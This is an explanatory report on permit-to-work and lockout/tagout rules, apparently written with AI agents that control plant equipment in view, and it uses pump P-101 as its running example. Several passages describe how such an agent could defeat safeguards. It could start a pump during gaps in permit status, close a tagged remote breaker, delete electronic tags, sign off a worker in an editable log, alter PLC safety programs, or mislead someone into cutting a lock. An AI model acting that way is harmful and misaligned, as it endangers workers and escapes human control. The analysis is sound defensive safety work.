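Part of the isolation check can be done by software that represents the P&ID as a graph, with equipment as points and pipes as the lines between them. The valve list for P-101 is complete if every route by which liquid could reach the pump passes through at least one valve on the list. Suppose the list includes the valves on both sides of the pump, but the drawing also shows a small bypass around the discharge valve. The tank could then drain back through the bypass onto the fitter. Ordinary software can reliably find such a route if it has the right graph. AI is most useful for producing that graph from the drawing,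 which is also where it is most likely to make mistakes.

In *GraphRAG for Engineering Diagrams*, Alimin and Schweidtmann (2026) asked AI models 19 questions about a drawing that was already machine-readable, including which valves a person would close to isolate a tank from everything upstream. GPT-5-mini got the best score, 91%, when it was given a graph of the plant as text. Models that saw only an image of the drawing averaged 63% on questions about tracing a path. They ran the tests in September 2025, so current models probably do better, but they note that most industrial drawings are still PDFs or on paper.

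The 91% is an average of marks for correctness, completeness, relatedness and coherence, not the share of correct answers, so a wrong answer can earn a good part of the score. One model gave the wrong pressure setting for a safety valve and still received 0.6 out of 1 for relatedness. GPT-5-mini marked the answers and also achieved the top score.

*From P&ID Drawings to Process Graphs* (Zhu, Duong and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of extracting the graph from an image, using Gemini 3.0 Pro on two drawings. In one, the model read the drawing and produced the graph in a single step. In the other, it only listed the equipment tags, and a second copy of the model, which never saw the drawing, inferred the connections from the tags, a process overview and general design rules. The two-stage method was more accurate.

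That result is less encouraging for isolation than it looks, because a model that infers connections from normal design practice will tend to describe a plant with a standard layout. It would miss a bypass that somebody added ten years ago, which could hurt the fitter.

*Enginuity* (2026) tested frontier models on figures from US military service manuals. The models found 61% to 87% of the components and scored 2.6 to 3.2 out of 5 on expert-written questions that required reasoning about the diagrams.

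An agent that identified each isolation correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get a list of 15 entirely right only about 86% of the time. That is poor if the agent writes the list alone, but the same agent would be very useful for checking a planner's list, provided that they do not both rely on the same outdated drawing.

The closest evidence on hazards comes from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. *HARNESS* (Das, Wiggins and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that compares work plans with more than 65,000 safety documents and reports missing hazards and controls. GPT-4 gave 20 of its reports 5 out of 5 for accuracy but 3 out of 5 for both completeness and specificity. The reports rarely contained made-up information, but they missed some risks particular to the site. The scores of 3 may be too high, because GPT-4 compared each report only with the work plan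 and would have missed a local hazard that neither document mentioned.

There appears to be no published accuracy figure for detecting clashes between permits, where two jobs are acceptable separately but dangerous together, as when one crew opens a gas pipe upwind of another. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (Iqbal, 2026) tested a related skill. Five models were nearly perfect at spotting one sensor reading above its limit, but consistently gave no early warning when several readings were high but still within their limits. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, which are far behind today's, so the result is more a reason to test current models on permit clashes than a prediction of how they would perform.

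The accidents suggest what such checks could catch. At Piper Alpha, a simple search for two permits with the same tag number might have failed, because the relief valve had its own tag. Software would have had to link the valve to pump A, which it could have done from the drawing. At Deer Park, an agent could have detected that one permit covered jobs with different respirators, that the form on conflicting work was missing, and that Blind 407 was on a pipe leading nowhere. The documents would not have shown that a locking device was on the wrong flange. At Olin, comparing the isolation plan with the permit would have helped only if the plan named the wrong disc, because the documents would have matched if the mistake happened in the field.

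### Could an agent issue a permit?

Under HSG250, people who issue permits should be trained and show that they are competent. A site could test an agent in a comparable way by giving it several hundred old permits with errors deliberately added and comparing its performance with that of experienced issuers. Given how quickly AI has improved, an agent may well pass the parts that involve reading documents, so that kind of competence is probably not the lasting obstacle.

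By signing a permit, the issuer asserts that isolations are in place at a particular pump, but an agent working from records can confirm only that somebody has reported them. HSG250 advises that electronic systems should not allow anyone to issue a permit remotely without a site visit. The guidance does not mention AI, but applied to an agent, it means that a person must still go to the pump. Groupe Euris' *Permit to Work*, a manual for an electronic permit system, similarly requires a check of conditions and controls at the worksite before a permit is issued for high-risk work.

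Cameras and position sensors could narrow the gap, but only if they show the right thing. At Deer Park, a record of "15 blinds, 15 tags hung" would have been true. A photograph of the tag for Blind 407 would have shown it on a railing, and the agent would have had to recognise this as a problem.

An agent also cannot bear legal responsibility. British and American safety law places duties on employers and other people, and an employer does not escape them by delegating to software. After the Deer Park accident, the US workplace safety regulator issued three citations to PEMEX and proposed a penalty of $49,650. If an agent issued the permit for P-101 and the pump then injured the fitter, the employer would have to justify letting the agent issue it. The ticked box at Deer Park suggests that putting a human issuer's name on the form does less to encourage care than people often hope.

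The best argument for automation is that paper systems already fail at cross-checking, which is tedious for people and easy for software. Nobody connected the two permits at Piper Alpha or reviewed nearby work at Deer Park. HSE's *Why are permit to work systems important?* advises sites to plan for an overload of permits at the start of a shift. An agent could compare each permit with all the others equally carefully, however many there were.

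An agent's ability to catch errors is a good argument for letting it withhold a permit, but a much weaker one for letting it grant one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one permit in 100 contains an error visible in the documents and the human issuer catches half of these, so one permit in 200 is issued with an error. An agent that independently catches 80% of such errors would cut that to one in 1,000, or to one in 500 if the issuer became complacent and stopped checking.

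But suppose that another 1 in 100 permits has an error visible only at the site, such as a tag on the wrong pipe, and that the issuer catches half of these too. The agent catches none of them. If the issuer stops checking the site, the share of permits with a missed site error doubles from 1 in 200 to 1 in 100, and the total number of missed errors is slightly higher than with no agent. HSE's advice to train people in the permit process, and not only in the software, therefore matters more when an agent is used.

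### The open permit on P-101

If the agent that controls the tank level can read the permit system, it can learn that a fitter is authorised to replace the seal on P-101, when the permit expires and which isolations it lists. That should be enough to make the agent leave the pump alone. But the permit does not show whether the disconnect is open now or where the fitter's hands are. People also sometimes start work without a permit, so the lack of one does not show that nobody is at the pump.

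In the electronic permit system that Hexagon documents, a permit changes from "Issued" to "Live" when the performing authority accepts it. An agent programmed to avoid only equipment with a "Live" permit could start P-101 just before acceptance, when the fitter may already be standing beside it. It could also start the pump while the permit is suspended and the seal is in the workshop, which would be very close to what happened at Piper Alpha. A safer rule is for the agent to leave the pump alone from the first isolation until the permit is cancelled.

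Sites also use different words for these stages. According to Hansard's *Offshore installations*, Cullen recognised that a standard permit system for the whole offshore industry was neither necessary nor practicable. That was reasonable for people who learn one site's forms, but somebody connecting an agent has to translate each site's statuses, and a mistake in the translation could go unnoticed until it causes a problem.

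The agent must also check permits for equipment that it does not command directly. For example, when the agent raises the tank's target level, the PLC may start pump P-101. If the agent checks permits only for pumps it starts itself, it will not check those for P-101.

At many plants, the control system has no record of the permit. The form is in a plastic sleeve near the pump, with a copy on a board in the control room, and neither changes any value the agent can read. The display correctly shows P-101 as stopped. Software that blocks commands while a permit is open cannot block the start command if it has no data about the permit. When the agent sends that command, the fitter's safety depends on whether somebody has locked the disconnect switch open.

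## Lockout/tagout

Lockout means securing an isolation with a lock while people work, and tagout means marking it with a warning tag, which has no physical effect. A padlock on P-101's disconnect switch protects the fitter even if the control system has no record of the job. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates both under 29 CFR 1910.147, issued in 1989.

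OSHA rule 1910.147 covers servicing and maintenance in which an unexpected start or a release of stored energy could hurt somebody, such as replacing the seal on P-101. It does not cover construction, agriculture, oil and gas drilling, or electric utilities' own power plants and lines. Separate OSHA rules cover the shock risk from working on or near conductors, such as the risk to an electrician inside the motor panel.

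### The sequence on P-101

The rule's text, in eCFR's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* (2020), sets out six steps in a fixed order, from preparation to verification. With the notices to other staff and the return to service added, the job on P-101 goes like this:

1. The fitter finds out what energy the pump holds and how to control it. The permit's list of hazards and isolations is the starting point.
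2. The fitter or a supervisor tells the people who operate the pump that it is going out of service.
3. An operator stops the pump in the normal way.
4. Somebody goes to the disconnect switch and the valves on both sides of the pump, and puts each in its safe position.
5. The fitter locks each of them there.
6. The fitter drains the casing and releases or blocks any other stored energy.
7. The fitter verifies that the isolation has worked.
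8. The fitter replaces the seal.
9. The fitter clears away tools, checks that the pump is intact and everybody is out of the way, removes the locks, and tells the operators before anyone starts the pump.

Locks block new energy from entering equipment but don't remove what is already stored there. OSHA's *The Control of Hazardous Energy* (2008), the agency's manual for its inspectors, describes a 2001 fire at a steel plant in Chesterton, Indiana. Workers had purged a gas pipe with nitrogen, but a low section still held a reactive liquid they did not know about. Steam heated the liquid, the pressure burst the pipe, and two people died. Investigators thought that reviewing the drawings and walking the whole line would probably have prevented the accident, and an agent could have helped with the drawings.

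The notice in step 2 goes to "affected employees", people whose jobs require them to operate the machine or work near it. An agent that starts P-101 also operates the machine, but it is software, so the rule does not require anyone to notify it. A site has good reason to notify it anyway, because an agent that has no record of the lockout may keep trying to start the pump as the tank level falls, and may leave a start request waiting in the PLC.

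Some jobs need power partway through, for example to check that a rewired motor turns in the right direction. The rule allows this if staff clear the tools, move everyone away, remove the locks, run the test, and then isolate and lock the machine again before work continues. While the locks are off, the agent can start P-101 like any other pump. The site should take the pump out of the agent's control before the first lock comes off, although this step is not in the rule.

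### Personal locks and who may remove them

Each lock carries the name of the person who applied it, and the employer may not use it for anything but lockout. It must be strong enough that nobody can remove it without excessive force or unusual techniques, such as cutting it with bolt cutters. Under OSHA's manual, nylon cable ties don't qualify as locks because a pocket knife can cut them.

Large jobs would need too many locks if every worker put one on every device. Eight workers and 15 devices would require 120. Instead, staff lock each device once and put the keys in a lockbox, and each worker adds a personal lock to the box. Nobody can get the keys until every worker has removed their lock.

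Word of mouth is not an acceptable substitute for a personal lockout or tagout device. In a 2005 case against Exelon Generating, the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which hears challenges to OSHA's citations, held that each worker in a group needs a personal device even when the site uses tags. OSHA does accept sign-in logs and identity cards as personal tags if they reliably show who is still at work. If a site keeps that log electronically and an agent can edit it, the agent could sign off a worker who is still inside the machine, which a personal padlock on the group lockbox would prevent.

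At a shift change, the incoming worker can apply a lock before the outgoing worker removes theirs. Alternatively, a "job lock" can stay on the lockbox from the first shift to the last. Incoming workers must generally verify the isolation themselves, and OSHA tells them not to rely on assurances from workers who have left.

Only the worker who applied a lock may remove it, unless that worker is unavailable. The employer may then have it removed under a written procedure that is as safe as removal by the worker. The employer must verify that the worker is not on the site, make all reasonable efforts to contact them, and make sure they know the lock has been removed before they start work there again. OSHA does not allow removal merely because the worker is elsewhere on the site.

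An agent could help find a lock's owner by searching badge records and sending messages, but its report could also lead somebody to cut off the wrong lock. For example, a badge record might show that a fitter left at 5:00 p.m. even though the fitter had come back through an open gate. The agent cannot remove a padlock itself, so it would most likely defeat one by giving a person false information.

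### Why a stop command is not isolation

The rule defines an energy isolating device as a mechanical device that physically prevents the transmission or release of energy, such as a manually operated circuit breaker, a disconnect switch or a line valve. It excludes "push buttons, selector switches and other control circuit type devices", and OSHA's manual also excludes safety interlocks and PLCs.

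On P-101, a stop button or a PLC output interrupts only the current in the starter's coil, so the motor will run if anything restores that current. OSHA lists component failures, program errors, magnetic interference, electrical surges and improper use among the ways a PLC's safety functions can fail. An open disconnect puts an air gap in the motor's power supply that none of those faults can close.

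The accidents that OSHA cited when it issued the rule mostly involved human error, not faulty electronics. OSHA's *Control of Hazardous Energy Sources (Lockout/Tagout)* (1989) describes an employee who bumped a toggle switch while dusting a control room, closing the door of an asphalt mixer on a man working inside it. In another case, a worker pressed the wrong switch and started a flour mixer that a trainee was cleaning. Both controls worked as designed, and P-101's would too if an agent started it without knowing about the fitter.

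Automatic starts have killed people too. A landfill worker in Colorado fell into a cardboard baler while clearing a jam, and the controls started the baler because they were set to do so whenever enough material had collected. In a hospital laundry, a cleaner propped open the door of a dryer and climbed in. An error light on the control panel showed that the dryer was out of service, but a colleague misread it and restarted the system. A conveyor then dropped 200 pounds of wet laundry into the dryer, which knocked out the prop and started the drying cycle. OSHA's manual includes both deaths as cases where nobody had locked out the machine.

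An AI agent acts through control-circuit devices, so it cannot create a valid isolation under this rule, however reliably it sends a stop command or confirms the result. It also cannot undo a properly locked isolation, because no command can close a padlocked disconnect. This holds even if the agent is malicious or an intruder controls the PLC, so the padlock is a much stronger safeguard than any instruction to the agent.

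The padlock protects against only the energy that it blocks. If the fitter locks the disconnect but relies on an unlocked motor-driven valve to hold back the tank's contents, the agent could open the valve. An agent that cannot start P-101 may well start the pump beside it. The lockout rule does not cover an independent machine that nobody is servicing, even if it could injure the fitter, although other duties, such as those on machine guards, may apply.

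Employers have asked OSHA about the boundary for decades. OSHA's index of its letters includes one on motor starter circuits from 1991, one on PLCs from 2008 and one on isolation devices from 2021. According to ISHN's *Understanding lockout/tagout regulations*, the agency has kept its strict definition but lets employers apply for a variance, and there have been proposals to accept some safety-rated controls instead.

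### The attempted start

Once the locks are on, workers usually verify the isolation by trying to start the machine. In the rule's non-mandatory sample procedure, the worker makes sure nobody is exposed, operates the normal start control, and then returns it to "off". OSHA's manual says that visual checks are usually not enough to show whether the isolation has worked, and that most cases require a test instrument or a deliberate attempt to start the machine.

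A death at a concrete pipe factory in Tennessee shows why the check for people comes first. A mixer operator switched off the machine's breaker without locking it and left to make a telephone call. A colleague who didn't know the breaker was already off tried to switch it off, turned it on instead, and climbed into the mixer to clean it. When the operator returned and pressed the mixer's switch to check that the power was off, the mixer started with the colleague inside.

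The test can also pass when the motor still has power. A motor that stays still is evidence of isolation only if the start command would otherwise have made it run. Suppose the fitter has locked the disconnect for the wrong pump, so P-101 still has power. If an agent or an interlock (a condition in the control system that blocks a start) is holding P-101 off, the motor will not move when the fitter presses start, and the fitter will conclude that it is safe to begin work.

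Suppose, for illustration, that one isolation in 100 is wrong and that the start command would run an unisolated pump 98% of the time. Only about one in 5,000 of the pumps that fail to start will then have power. If something in the control system always blocks the start, the figure is one in 100, the same as with no test.

Many ordinary conditions can block a start:

- The selector switch is in automatic, so the local start button does nothing.
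- The motor's overload protection has tripped, or somebody has pressed the emergency stop.
- The PLC has detected that the suction valve is closed, and its program will not let the pump run dry.
- The agent, or software that checks its commands, is refusing to start a pump that has an open permit.

The suction valve complicates the start test because closing it is part of the isolation. The fitter can do an extra start test on the electrical supply before anyone closes the valves, but the rule still requires verification once all the locks are on. Permit-checking software creates a similar problem. It is sensible to block commands to P-101 while a permit is open, but if the fitter tests the isolation through the same software, the test will pass even if the isolation has failed.

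The start test is meaningful only if the same command would run the pump with the power connected. The most convincing way to establish this is to run the pump from the same control just before isolating it. The fitter then stops the pump, locks the disconnect, and repeats the command with the selector in the same position, no trips or emergency stops active, every interlock satisfied, and any hold by the agent released. The hold can be reapplied after the test.

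Sometimes staff cannot run the pump first, because it has failed or the process does not allow it, but they may still be able to check that the command reached the starter. If the coil has its own power supply, it will click as it pulls in while the motor stays still, which is good evidence that the control side works and the power side is open. In many starters, however, the coil takes its power from the same disconnect, so it will not click and somebody will need to measure the voltage.

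Some machines have no start button. OSHA's manual gives the example of one wired directly to an electronic on-demand signal, and concludes that a procedure based on a start/stop button would not tell workers how to verify its isolation. A pump that only an agent can start presents the same problem. The site could have the agent send the start command, but the agent's statement that it did so is not enough, because something between the agent and the starter may have blocked the command. Someone needs to see the PLC output switch on, preferably at the output terminal.

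The law is not fully settled for machines without an on/off switch. In *Interstate Brands* (2003), an employer's programme called for a visual check and an attempted restart, but one piece of equipment had no on/off switch and the programme offered no alternative. A split Review Commission threw out the citation because OSHA had not shown that the visual check was inadequate in that case. OSHA's manual treats the decision as limited to its facts.

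After the test, the fitter must also cancel the start command. If the PLC's start output stays on and the starter follows it, P-101 will start as soon as someone closes the disconnect after the job. The sample procedure includes a check that the controls are in neutral before anyone removes the locks. With an agent involved, that check should cover the panel switches, the start bit in the PLC, and any start request the agent is still trying to carry out.

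Even a perfect start test shows only that the motor does not run. Part of the circuit can still be live, so anyone who will touch conductors also needs a test for absence of voltage.

### Tags, remote controls and utilities

A tag works only if people read and obey it, so an employer must use a lock on any device that can take one, unless the employer can show that tags give equal protection. Showing this requires at least one extra measure, such as removing a fuse or a valve handle. Devices installed since January 2, 1990 must be able to take a lock.

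OSHA's manual describes a fatal accident at a West Virginia power plant where a tag was the only protection. Contractors were wiping down compartments in a switch house. The plant's staff had opened and tagged the circuit breaker but had not locked it. Staff then energised the equipment without the contractors' knowledge, and a 53-year-old electrician died after touching two 6,900-volt terminals.

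An agent cannot see a paper tag. This hardly matters on a hand-operated switch, which the agent cannot move, but it is more dangerous on a circuit breaker that the control system can close through a motor or a spring. If an operator opens the breaker from the control room and hangs a tag on it, an agent with access can close it again. Staff can prevent this by racking the breaker out (withdrawing it from its live connections) and locking it there.

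Valves need the same care, because a motor-driven valve stays closed only while nobody commands its motor to open it. Staff need to cut off the motor's power and, where possible, lock the valve itself. Many air-operated valves have a spring that moves them when the air supply fails. If the spring opens the valve, shutting off the air would release the liquid that the fitter wants to hold back. Check valves, which let liquid flow only one way, may not be good enough either, as OSHA warns that they can leak or stick open.

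Electric utilities work under a different rule, 29 CFR 1910.269, partly because their switches may be many miles from the crew. According to an OSHA letter about transmission lines, before work on a de-energized line, the employer must open every switch through which a known source could feed the line, make each switch inoperable if its design permits, and tag it. If a switch can be controlled remotely, the rule also requires the employer to tag the points of control and, where the design allows, disable the remote control.

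At a modern utility, the point of control is often a screen, and the tag can be a record in the supervisory system's database. When an operator places a tag on a breaker's symbol, the software blocks commands to close that breaker. This is better than a paper tag in one respect, because the software applies the same check to agents and people. But an agent could delete the tag if its account can remove tags, or bypass it if the agent can reach the breaker's controller by another route.

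The person who manages the tags may also be far from the crew. OSHA (1997) replied to questions from the utility PacifiCorp, which used a system operator to manage group lockout at its main plant and had unstaffed hydroelectric sites several miles away. A crew at such a site has an especially strong reason to disable remote control at the equipment. Utility crews test lines and usually ground them before treating them as dead, so an electronic tag is seldom their only protection.

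| Protection | Could an agent with write access defeat it? |
| --- | --- |
| Hand-operated disconnect, open and padlocked | No |
| Hand-operated disconnect, open with a tag only | Not directly, but a person could close it on the agent's advice |
| Stop command or software hold in the PLC | Yes |
| Remotely operated breaker, open with a paper tag | Yes |
| The same breaker, racked out and locked | No |
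| Motor-driven valve, closed but still powered | Yes |
| Electronic tag in the supervisory system | Yes, if its account can remove tags or it has another route to the equipment |
| Remote control disabled by a physical switch at the equipment | No, provided that the switch disconnects the remote command in the wiring |

### Injuries and citations

Safety literature often credits the lockout rule with preventing 120 deaths and 50,000 injuries a year, as ISHN's *OSHA The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout) 1910.147* (2017) does. This claim is based on a 1989 forecast rather than a count. OSHA expected the rule to prevent about 122 deaths a year, along with 28,400 injuries serious enough to cause lost workdays and 31,900 others. The forecast injuries total about 60,000, so the 50,000 figure does not come directly from the original forecast.

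OSHA's later review of the rule, *The Control of Hazardous Energy (Lockout/Tagout)* (2000), states that the rule protected 3.3 million workers at one million facilities and had reduced deaths. An independent study, *Effects of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's control of hazardous energy* (Bulzacchelli, Vernick and colleagues, 2007), was less favourable. It compared death rates from 1980 to 2001, before and after the rule took effect in 1990.

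Machinery deaths in manufacturing barely changed in the 1980s, then fell by about 4.6% a year. Over the same period, they fell by about 4.5% a year in construction, which the lockout/tagout rule does not cover, so the decline in manufacturing is not clear evidence that the rule worked. After adjusting for the economy and the workforce, the estimated change associated with the rule was an increase of 0.05 deaths per 100,000 full-time production workers, with a 95% confidence interval from a decrease of 0.14 to an increase of 0.25.

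This result is no reason to doubt that padlocks work. The study had only a 50% to 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as OSHA expected, and it counted all machinery deaths because death records do not identify failures of lockout. The researchers suggest that some employers had used locks before the rule and others ignored it afterwards. *Circumstances of Fatal Lockout/Tagout-Related Injuries in Manufacturing* (Bulzacchelli, Vernick and colleagues, 2008), a review of OSHA's accident summaries, concludes that lockout could have prevented many of the deaths. A plant that relies on locks to protect people when it connects an agent should therefore check that staff use them.

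Citations suggest that many employers still break the rule. Occupational Health & Safety's *Beyond the Rankings* (2026) reports that lockout/tagout ranked third in OSHA's preliminary list of most-cited standards for fiscal 2026, with 1,863 violations, behind fall protection and hazard communication. The list covers only federal inspections, and state programmes roughly double the total.

*Lockout/Tagout's Evidence Gap* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2026), a fuller analysis that includes the state programmes, counts 4,771 lockout violations at 2,563 employers in fiscal 2025. Penalties totalled about $21.9 million, or roughly $4,600 per violation. Written procedures accounted for 1,491 violations, training for 1,000 and periodic inspections for 920, together 71.5% of the total. Sam Nugent, who wrote the article, concludes that almost none of the violations concerned a missing lock. The article's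 keywords link Nugent to Zentri, which suggests a commercial interest in the subject.

The counts do not show that missing locks are rare, because an inspector can discover months later that a document is missing, but not that a worker once failed to use a lock. Some of the 1,491 violations may also involve workers who skipped the lock, since the rule requires employers to use their procedures as well as write them.

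Poor paperwork can be dangerous. In a case against Drexel Chemical, the company appeared to have copied OSHA's sample procedure without filling in any of the blanks, so the procedure did not give the locations of the isolating devices. An agent could probably do much of the drafting for each machine, but somebody would have to check the procedures against the equipment. The agent could also produce thousands of pages of convincing procedures for a plant where nobody locks out the equipment.

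### The British rule

The nearest British equivalent is regulation 19 of the Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998. It requires employers to provide suitable means of isolating equipment from all its energy sources, where appropriate, and to take appropriate measures so that reconnection does not put anyone at risk. It differs mainly in setting a goal and leaving the method to the employer. It has no fixed sequence, no rule about who may remove a lock, and no list of devices that do not count as isolation.

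HSE's guidance describes isolation as a secure break in the energy supply that rules out inadvertent reconnection. A PLC output that an agent can switch back on would be very hard to defend as a secure break. In Britain that conclusion rests on a judgment about what is suitable, whereas the American rule excludes control-circuit devices by definition.

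## Safety-rated controls as a substitute for the lock

American employers have argued for decades that some control circuits are reliable enough to replace the padlock, at least for short jobs. OSHA's 1989 lockout rule does not accept control circuits as isolation, but the agency plans to reconsider this exclusion. Although the rule was not written with AI agents in mind, the exclusion also stops them from undoing an isolation. If OSHA relaxed the exclusion, that protection would depend on how each circuit was built.

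### How a safety-rated circuit stops a machine

Suppose opening the coupling guard on P-101 is meant to stop the pump. In an ordinary design, a switch on the guard signals the PLC, the PLC turns off its output, and the motor starter opens. A single fault, such as an output that sticks on or a power contact that welds shut, can keep the pump running with the guard open.

A safety-rated circuit duplicates its critical parts. The guard switch has two contacts, each with its own wires to a safety relay, a device that compares the two signals and cuts the power. When the guard opens, the relay releases two contactors (heavy-duty electrical switches) wired in series in the motor's supply, so either one can stop the motor by itself.

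The circuit also monitors itself so that it detects one fault before a second one occurs. Each contactor has a small auxiliary contact that is mechanically linked to its power contacts and cannot close while one of them is welded shut. The relay checks both auxiliary contacts before it lets the motor run again. If either is still open, the pump stays off until somebody repairs the fault. A broken wire or a loss of control power has the same effect as opening the guard.

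After the guard is closed, somebody must press and release a reset button before a separate command can start the pump's motor. The button should be where the person pressing it can see the danger area clearly, and out of reach from inside that area. ISO 13849-1, an international standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, requires the reset to be a deliberate manual act that does not itself start the machine.

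Duplicating a contactor reduces risk much less when some failures affect both contactors. Suppose each contactor fails to open once in 10,000 demands. If the failures were independent, both would fail together once in 100 million demands. But if 2% of failures affect both contactors, for example because the same surge welds them, both fail together about once in 500,000 demands, and these common-cause failures account for nearly all of the remaining risk.

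ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions by their probability of dangerous failure per hour. The highest grade, performance level e, requires a probability of less than one in ten million, or roughly one dangerous failure in 1,100 years of continuous operation. This figure is an estimate of how often hardware fails and does not include the chance that somebody changes the program.

Many newer machines use a safety PLC in place of separate relays. Occupational Health & Safety (2008) points out that safety PLCs are programmable, like standard controllers, and can work differently depending on the worker's task. A safety PLC typically runs the safety program on two channels and compares the results. This comparison detects a failed channel, but not a mistaken program that both channels run correctly.

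| Event | Ordinary PLC output | Hard-wired safety relay | Safety PLC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One output sticks on | Pump may keep running | Pump stops | Pump stops |
| One power contact welds shut | Pump keeps running | Pump stops and cannot restart | Pump stops and cannot restart |
| Somebody closes the guard | Pump may restart | Pump waits for a reset | Pump waits for a reset |
| Somebody loads a faulty program | Pump follows it | There is no program to change | Both channels follow it |

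### The exception for minor servicing

The lockout rule's minor-servicing exception already lets employers use circuits like these for small tool changes, adjustments and similar tasks during normal production. The work must be routine, repetitive and integral to using the machine for production, and the employer must provide another effective form of protection. Clearing a jam on a packaging line may qualify, but replacing the seal on P-101 does not, because the pump is out of production and partly dismantled.

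General Motors and the United Auto Workers union tested the limits of this exception with a "monitored power system" they had developed, which removed hazardous motion from a whole production cell. The system had redundant parts, monitored itself and went to a safe condition if it failed, and its hardware prevented other controls from bypassing it. Before entering, each worker put a personal lock on a box at the gate.

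OSHA (1999) replied that the system alone would not satisfy the lockout rule, because it relied on control circuits. The agency would not approve a variance (permission to depart from a rule) for General Motors' whole operation, because it could not judge whether the system would be as safe as lockout on machines the agency had not seen. It accepted such a system for minor servicing if the system met the American machine-tool standards and the employer analysed the hazards of each case.

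OSHA may have been more flexible the year before. ISHN's *Lockout or tagout?* describes a January 1998 letter about a "safety disconnect system" intended for larger jobs as well. The worker opened a switch and locked it, and a light came on only after the system confirmed that no energy was reaching the drives. OSHA withdrew many older interpretations when it issued its 2008 enforcement manual, so an employer should check whether the letter still applies before relying on it.

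The agency's clearest statement about PLCs came in a January 2008 letter to the chewing-gum maker Wrigley. The company's PLC opened two contactors in series, which cut power to every point an operator might touch during minor servicing. OSHA (2008) replied that such a system is not an energy isolating device and that the agency presumes its protection to be ineffective. An employer can overcome the presumption, for minor servicing only, with a hazard analysis of the particular system, and must also design, install, use and maintain the system according to good engineering practice.

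The letter does not mention AI, but it lists program errors and improper use among the hazards. If an agent could alter Wrigley's PLC program, a hazard analysis that left out the agent would be hard to defend. An analysis done before the agent was introduced would need revising, even if the contactors had not changed.

### General Motors Delco and "unexpected" start-up

The lockout rule applies where an "unexpected" start-up or release of energy could hurt somebody, and employers have also used that word to avoid lockout. In *Reich v. General Motors Corp., Delco Chassis Division* (1996), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit considered machines whose controls warned workers before a restart. According to *LOTO 4.0*, an article from the regulatory-compliance company 3E, the court held that employers need not use lockout if they can show that automated systems eliminate the possibility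 of an unexpected start.

OSHA (1999) maintained in an October letter that, despite the word "unexpected," workers must keep their bodies out of energized danger areas, except during properly protected minor servicing. Most decisions of the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission have nevertheless followed the court, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's analysis, *OSHA's Proposed Changes to Lockout/Tagout Rule Issued*.

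In 2016 OSHA proposed deleting the word "unexpected" from its lockout rule. Haynes Boone considered this a substantive change, because it would make it harder for employers to defend automated controls that warn workers of a start. Packaging World (2016) reported the objection that employers would always have to use lockout, because they could no longer avoid it by showing that a start-up could not be unexpected. The word is still in the rule.

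The Delco argument applies poorly to agents. A warning makes a start-up less surprising, but it protects only a person who notices it and has time to get clear. Ten seconds may be enough for the fitter at P-101 to pull back from the shaft, but not for someone inside a mixer. The warning must also come before every start. If an agent can edit the program that gives the warning, or can start the motor without triggering it, the employer cannot claim that the controls have eliminated unexpected starts.

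### From the Nucor variance to the 2026 agenda

In April 2016 OSHA allowed Nucor Steel Connecticut, which makes steel rod and reinforcing bar, to use a control circuit in place of full lockout for one task, grinding the rolls on a mill stand. The company proposed a trapped-key system, in which a worker must remove a key to make the machine safe and put it back before the machine can restart. Safety-rated relays cut the power and monitored one another. The key went into a group lockbox, so the machine could not restart until the workers released the key.

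OSHA explained its reasoning in a request for information in the Federal Register (2019). It had asked whether the exposed workers kept personal control over the restart, whether they could verify that the power was off, and whether the employer could account for everyone before restarting. It judged the system as a whole and found it as effective as lockout for that task. A welded contact or a relay error would not cause a critical failure without alerting workers, who could also test the system by trying to start the machine. OSHA also considered attempts to bypass the system.

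The Nucor case led the agency to ask whether it should change the rule for everyone. It suggested that control circuits might suit work, such as setting up a machine, that is too extensive for the minor-servicing exception but does not involve taking much of the machine apart or entering places that are hard to escape quickly. The seal job on P-101 would not fit that description either, because the fitter has to take the pump apart.

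In its 2019 request, OSHA asked detailed questions about failed components, redundancy and workers' control over their own safety. It also asked about UL 6420, a product standard for remotely controlled isolating equipment. Under that standard, the equipment is an extra means of isolation downstream of the required disconnect and does not replace it. OSHA asked about malware and tampering only in connection with robots. Its questions on control circuits did not mention that someone might change a safety program over a network.

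Meanwhile, the industry's voluntary standard had moved further than the law toward accepting alternatives to lockout. OSHA based its 1989 rule mainly on the 1982 edition of ANSI Z244.1. The 2016 edition still made lockout the primary method and allowed an alternative only after the employer had justified it, assessed the risks and documented them. According to 3E, the 2024 edition, ANSI/ASSP Z244.1, gives alternative methods equal status with lockout and adds cybersecurity considerations. Employers may follow it, but a new ANSI standard does not by itself change federal requirements.

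The July 3 regulatory agenda then scheduled OSHA's proposed lockout rule for publication by November, and the proposal would probably cover computer-based controls, according to Safety+Health's *Trump administration issues latest regulatory agenda* (2026). The agenda entry, which appears in SAFTENG's *OSHA Plans to submit another NPRM for LOTO in November*, classes the project as deregulatory. In it, OSHA argues that the existing rule "significantly and unjustifiably impedes technological innovation". The sections on legal basis, alternatives, costs and risks are all marked "under development".

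As of early December 2026, OSHA does not appear to have published the proposal. Occupational Health & Safety's *Regulatory Updates in 2027* (2026), a round-up dated November 24, highlights changes on first aid, head protection, chemical hazards and heat, and its summary does not mention lockout. This is weak evidence, because OSHA could have published the proposal in the following days. Even then, employers' duties would not change until OSHA had considered public comments and issued a final rule, so the 1989 exclusion of control circuits still stands.

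### The arguments over changing the rule

Peters (2026), in *Written Testimony of Melissa K. Peters*, made the fullest case for change at a House subcommittee hearing in May. Peters defends employers in OSHA cases and used to prosecute them for California's safety agency. She argued that the lockout rule is "frozen in 1989 technology" and gives employers little reason to buy better equipment. Her example was a packaging line with a light curtain, a row of light beams that detects a person reaching in. She said the line's electrical system can stop in under 20 milliseconds, while a full lockout to clear one jam adds time and complexity.

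Her most important claim is that workers skip lockout on short, frequent jobs. From her experience on both sides, she considers shortcuts the largest contributor to lockout-related injuries and deaths. She gives no figures, but the claim is plausible, and several of the deaths described in OSHA's manual happened because nobody had locked the machine.

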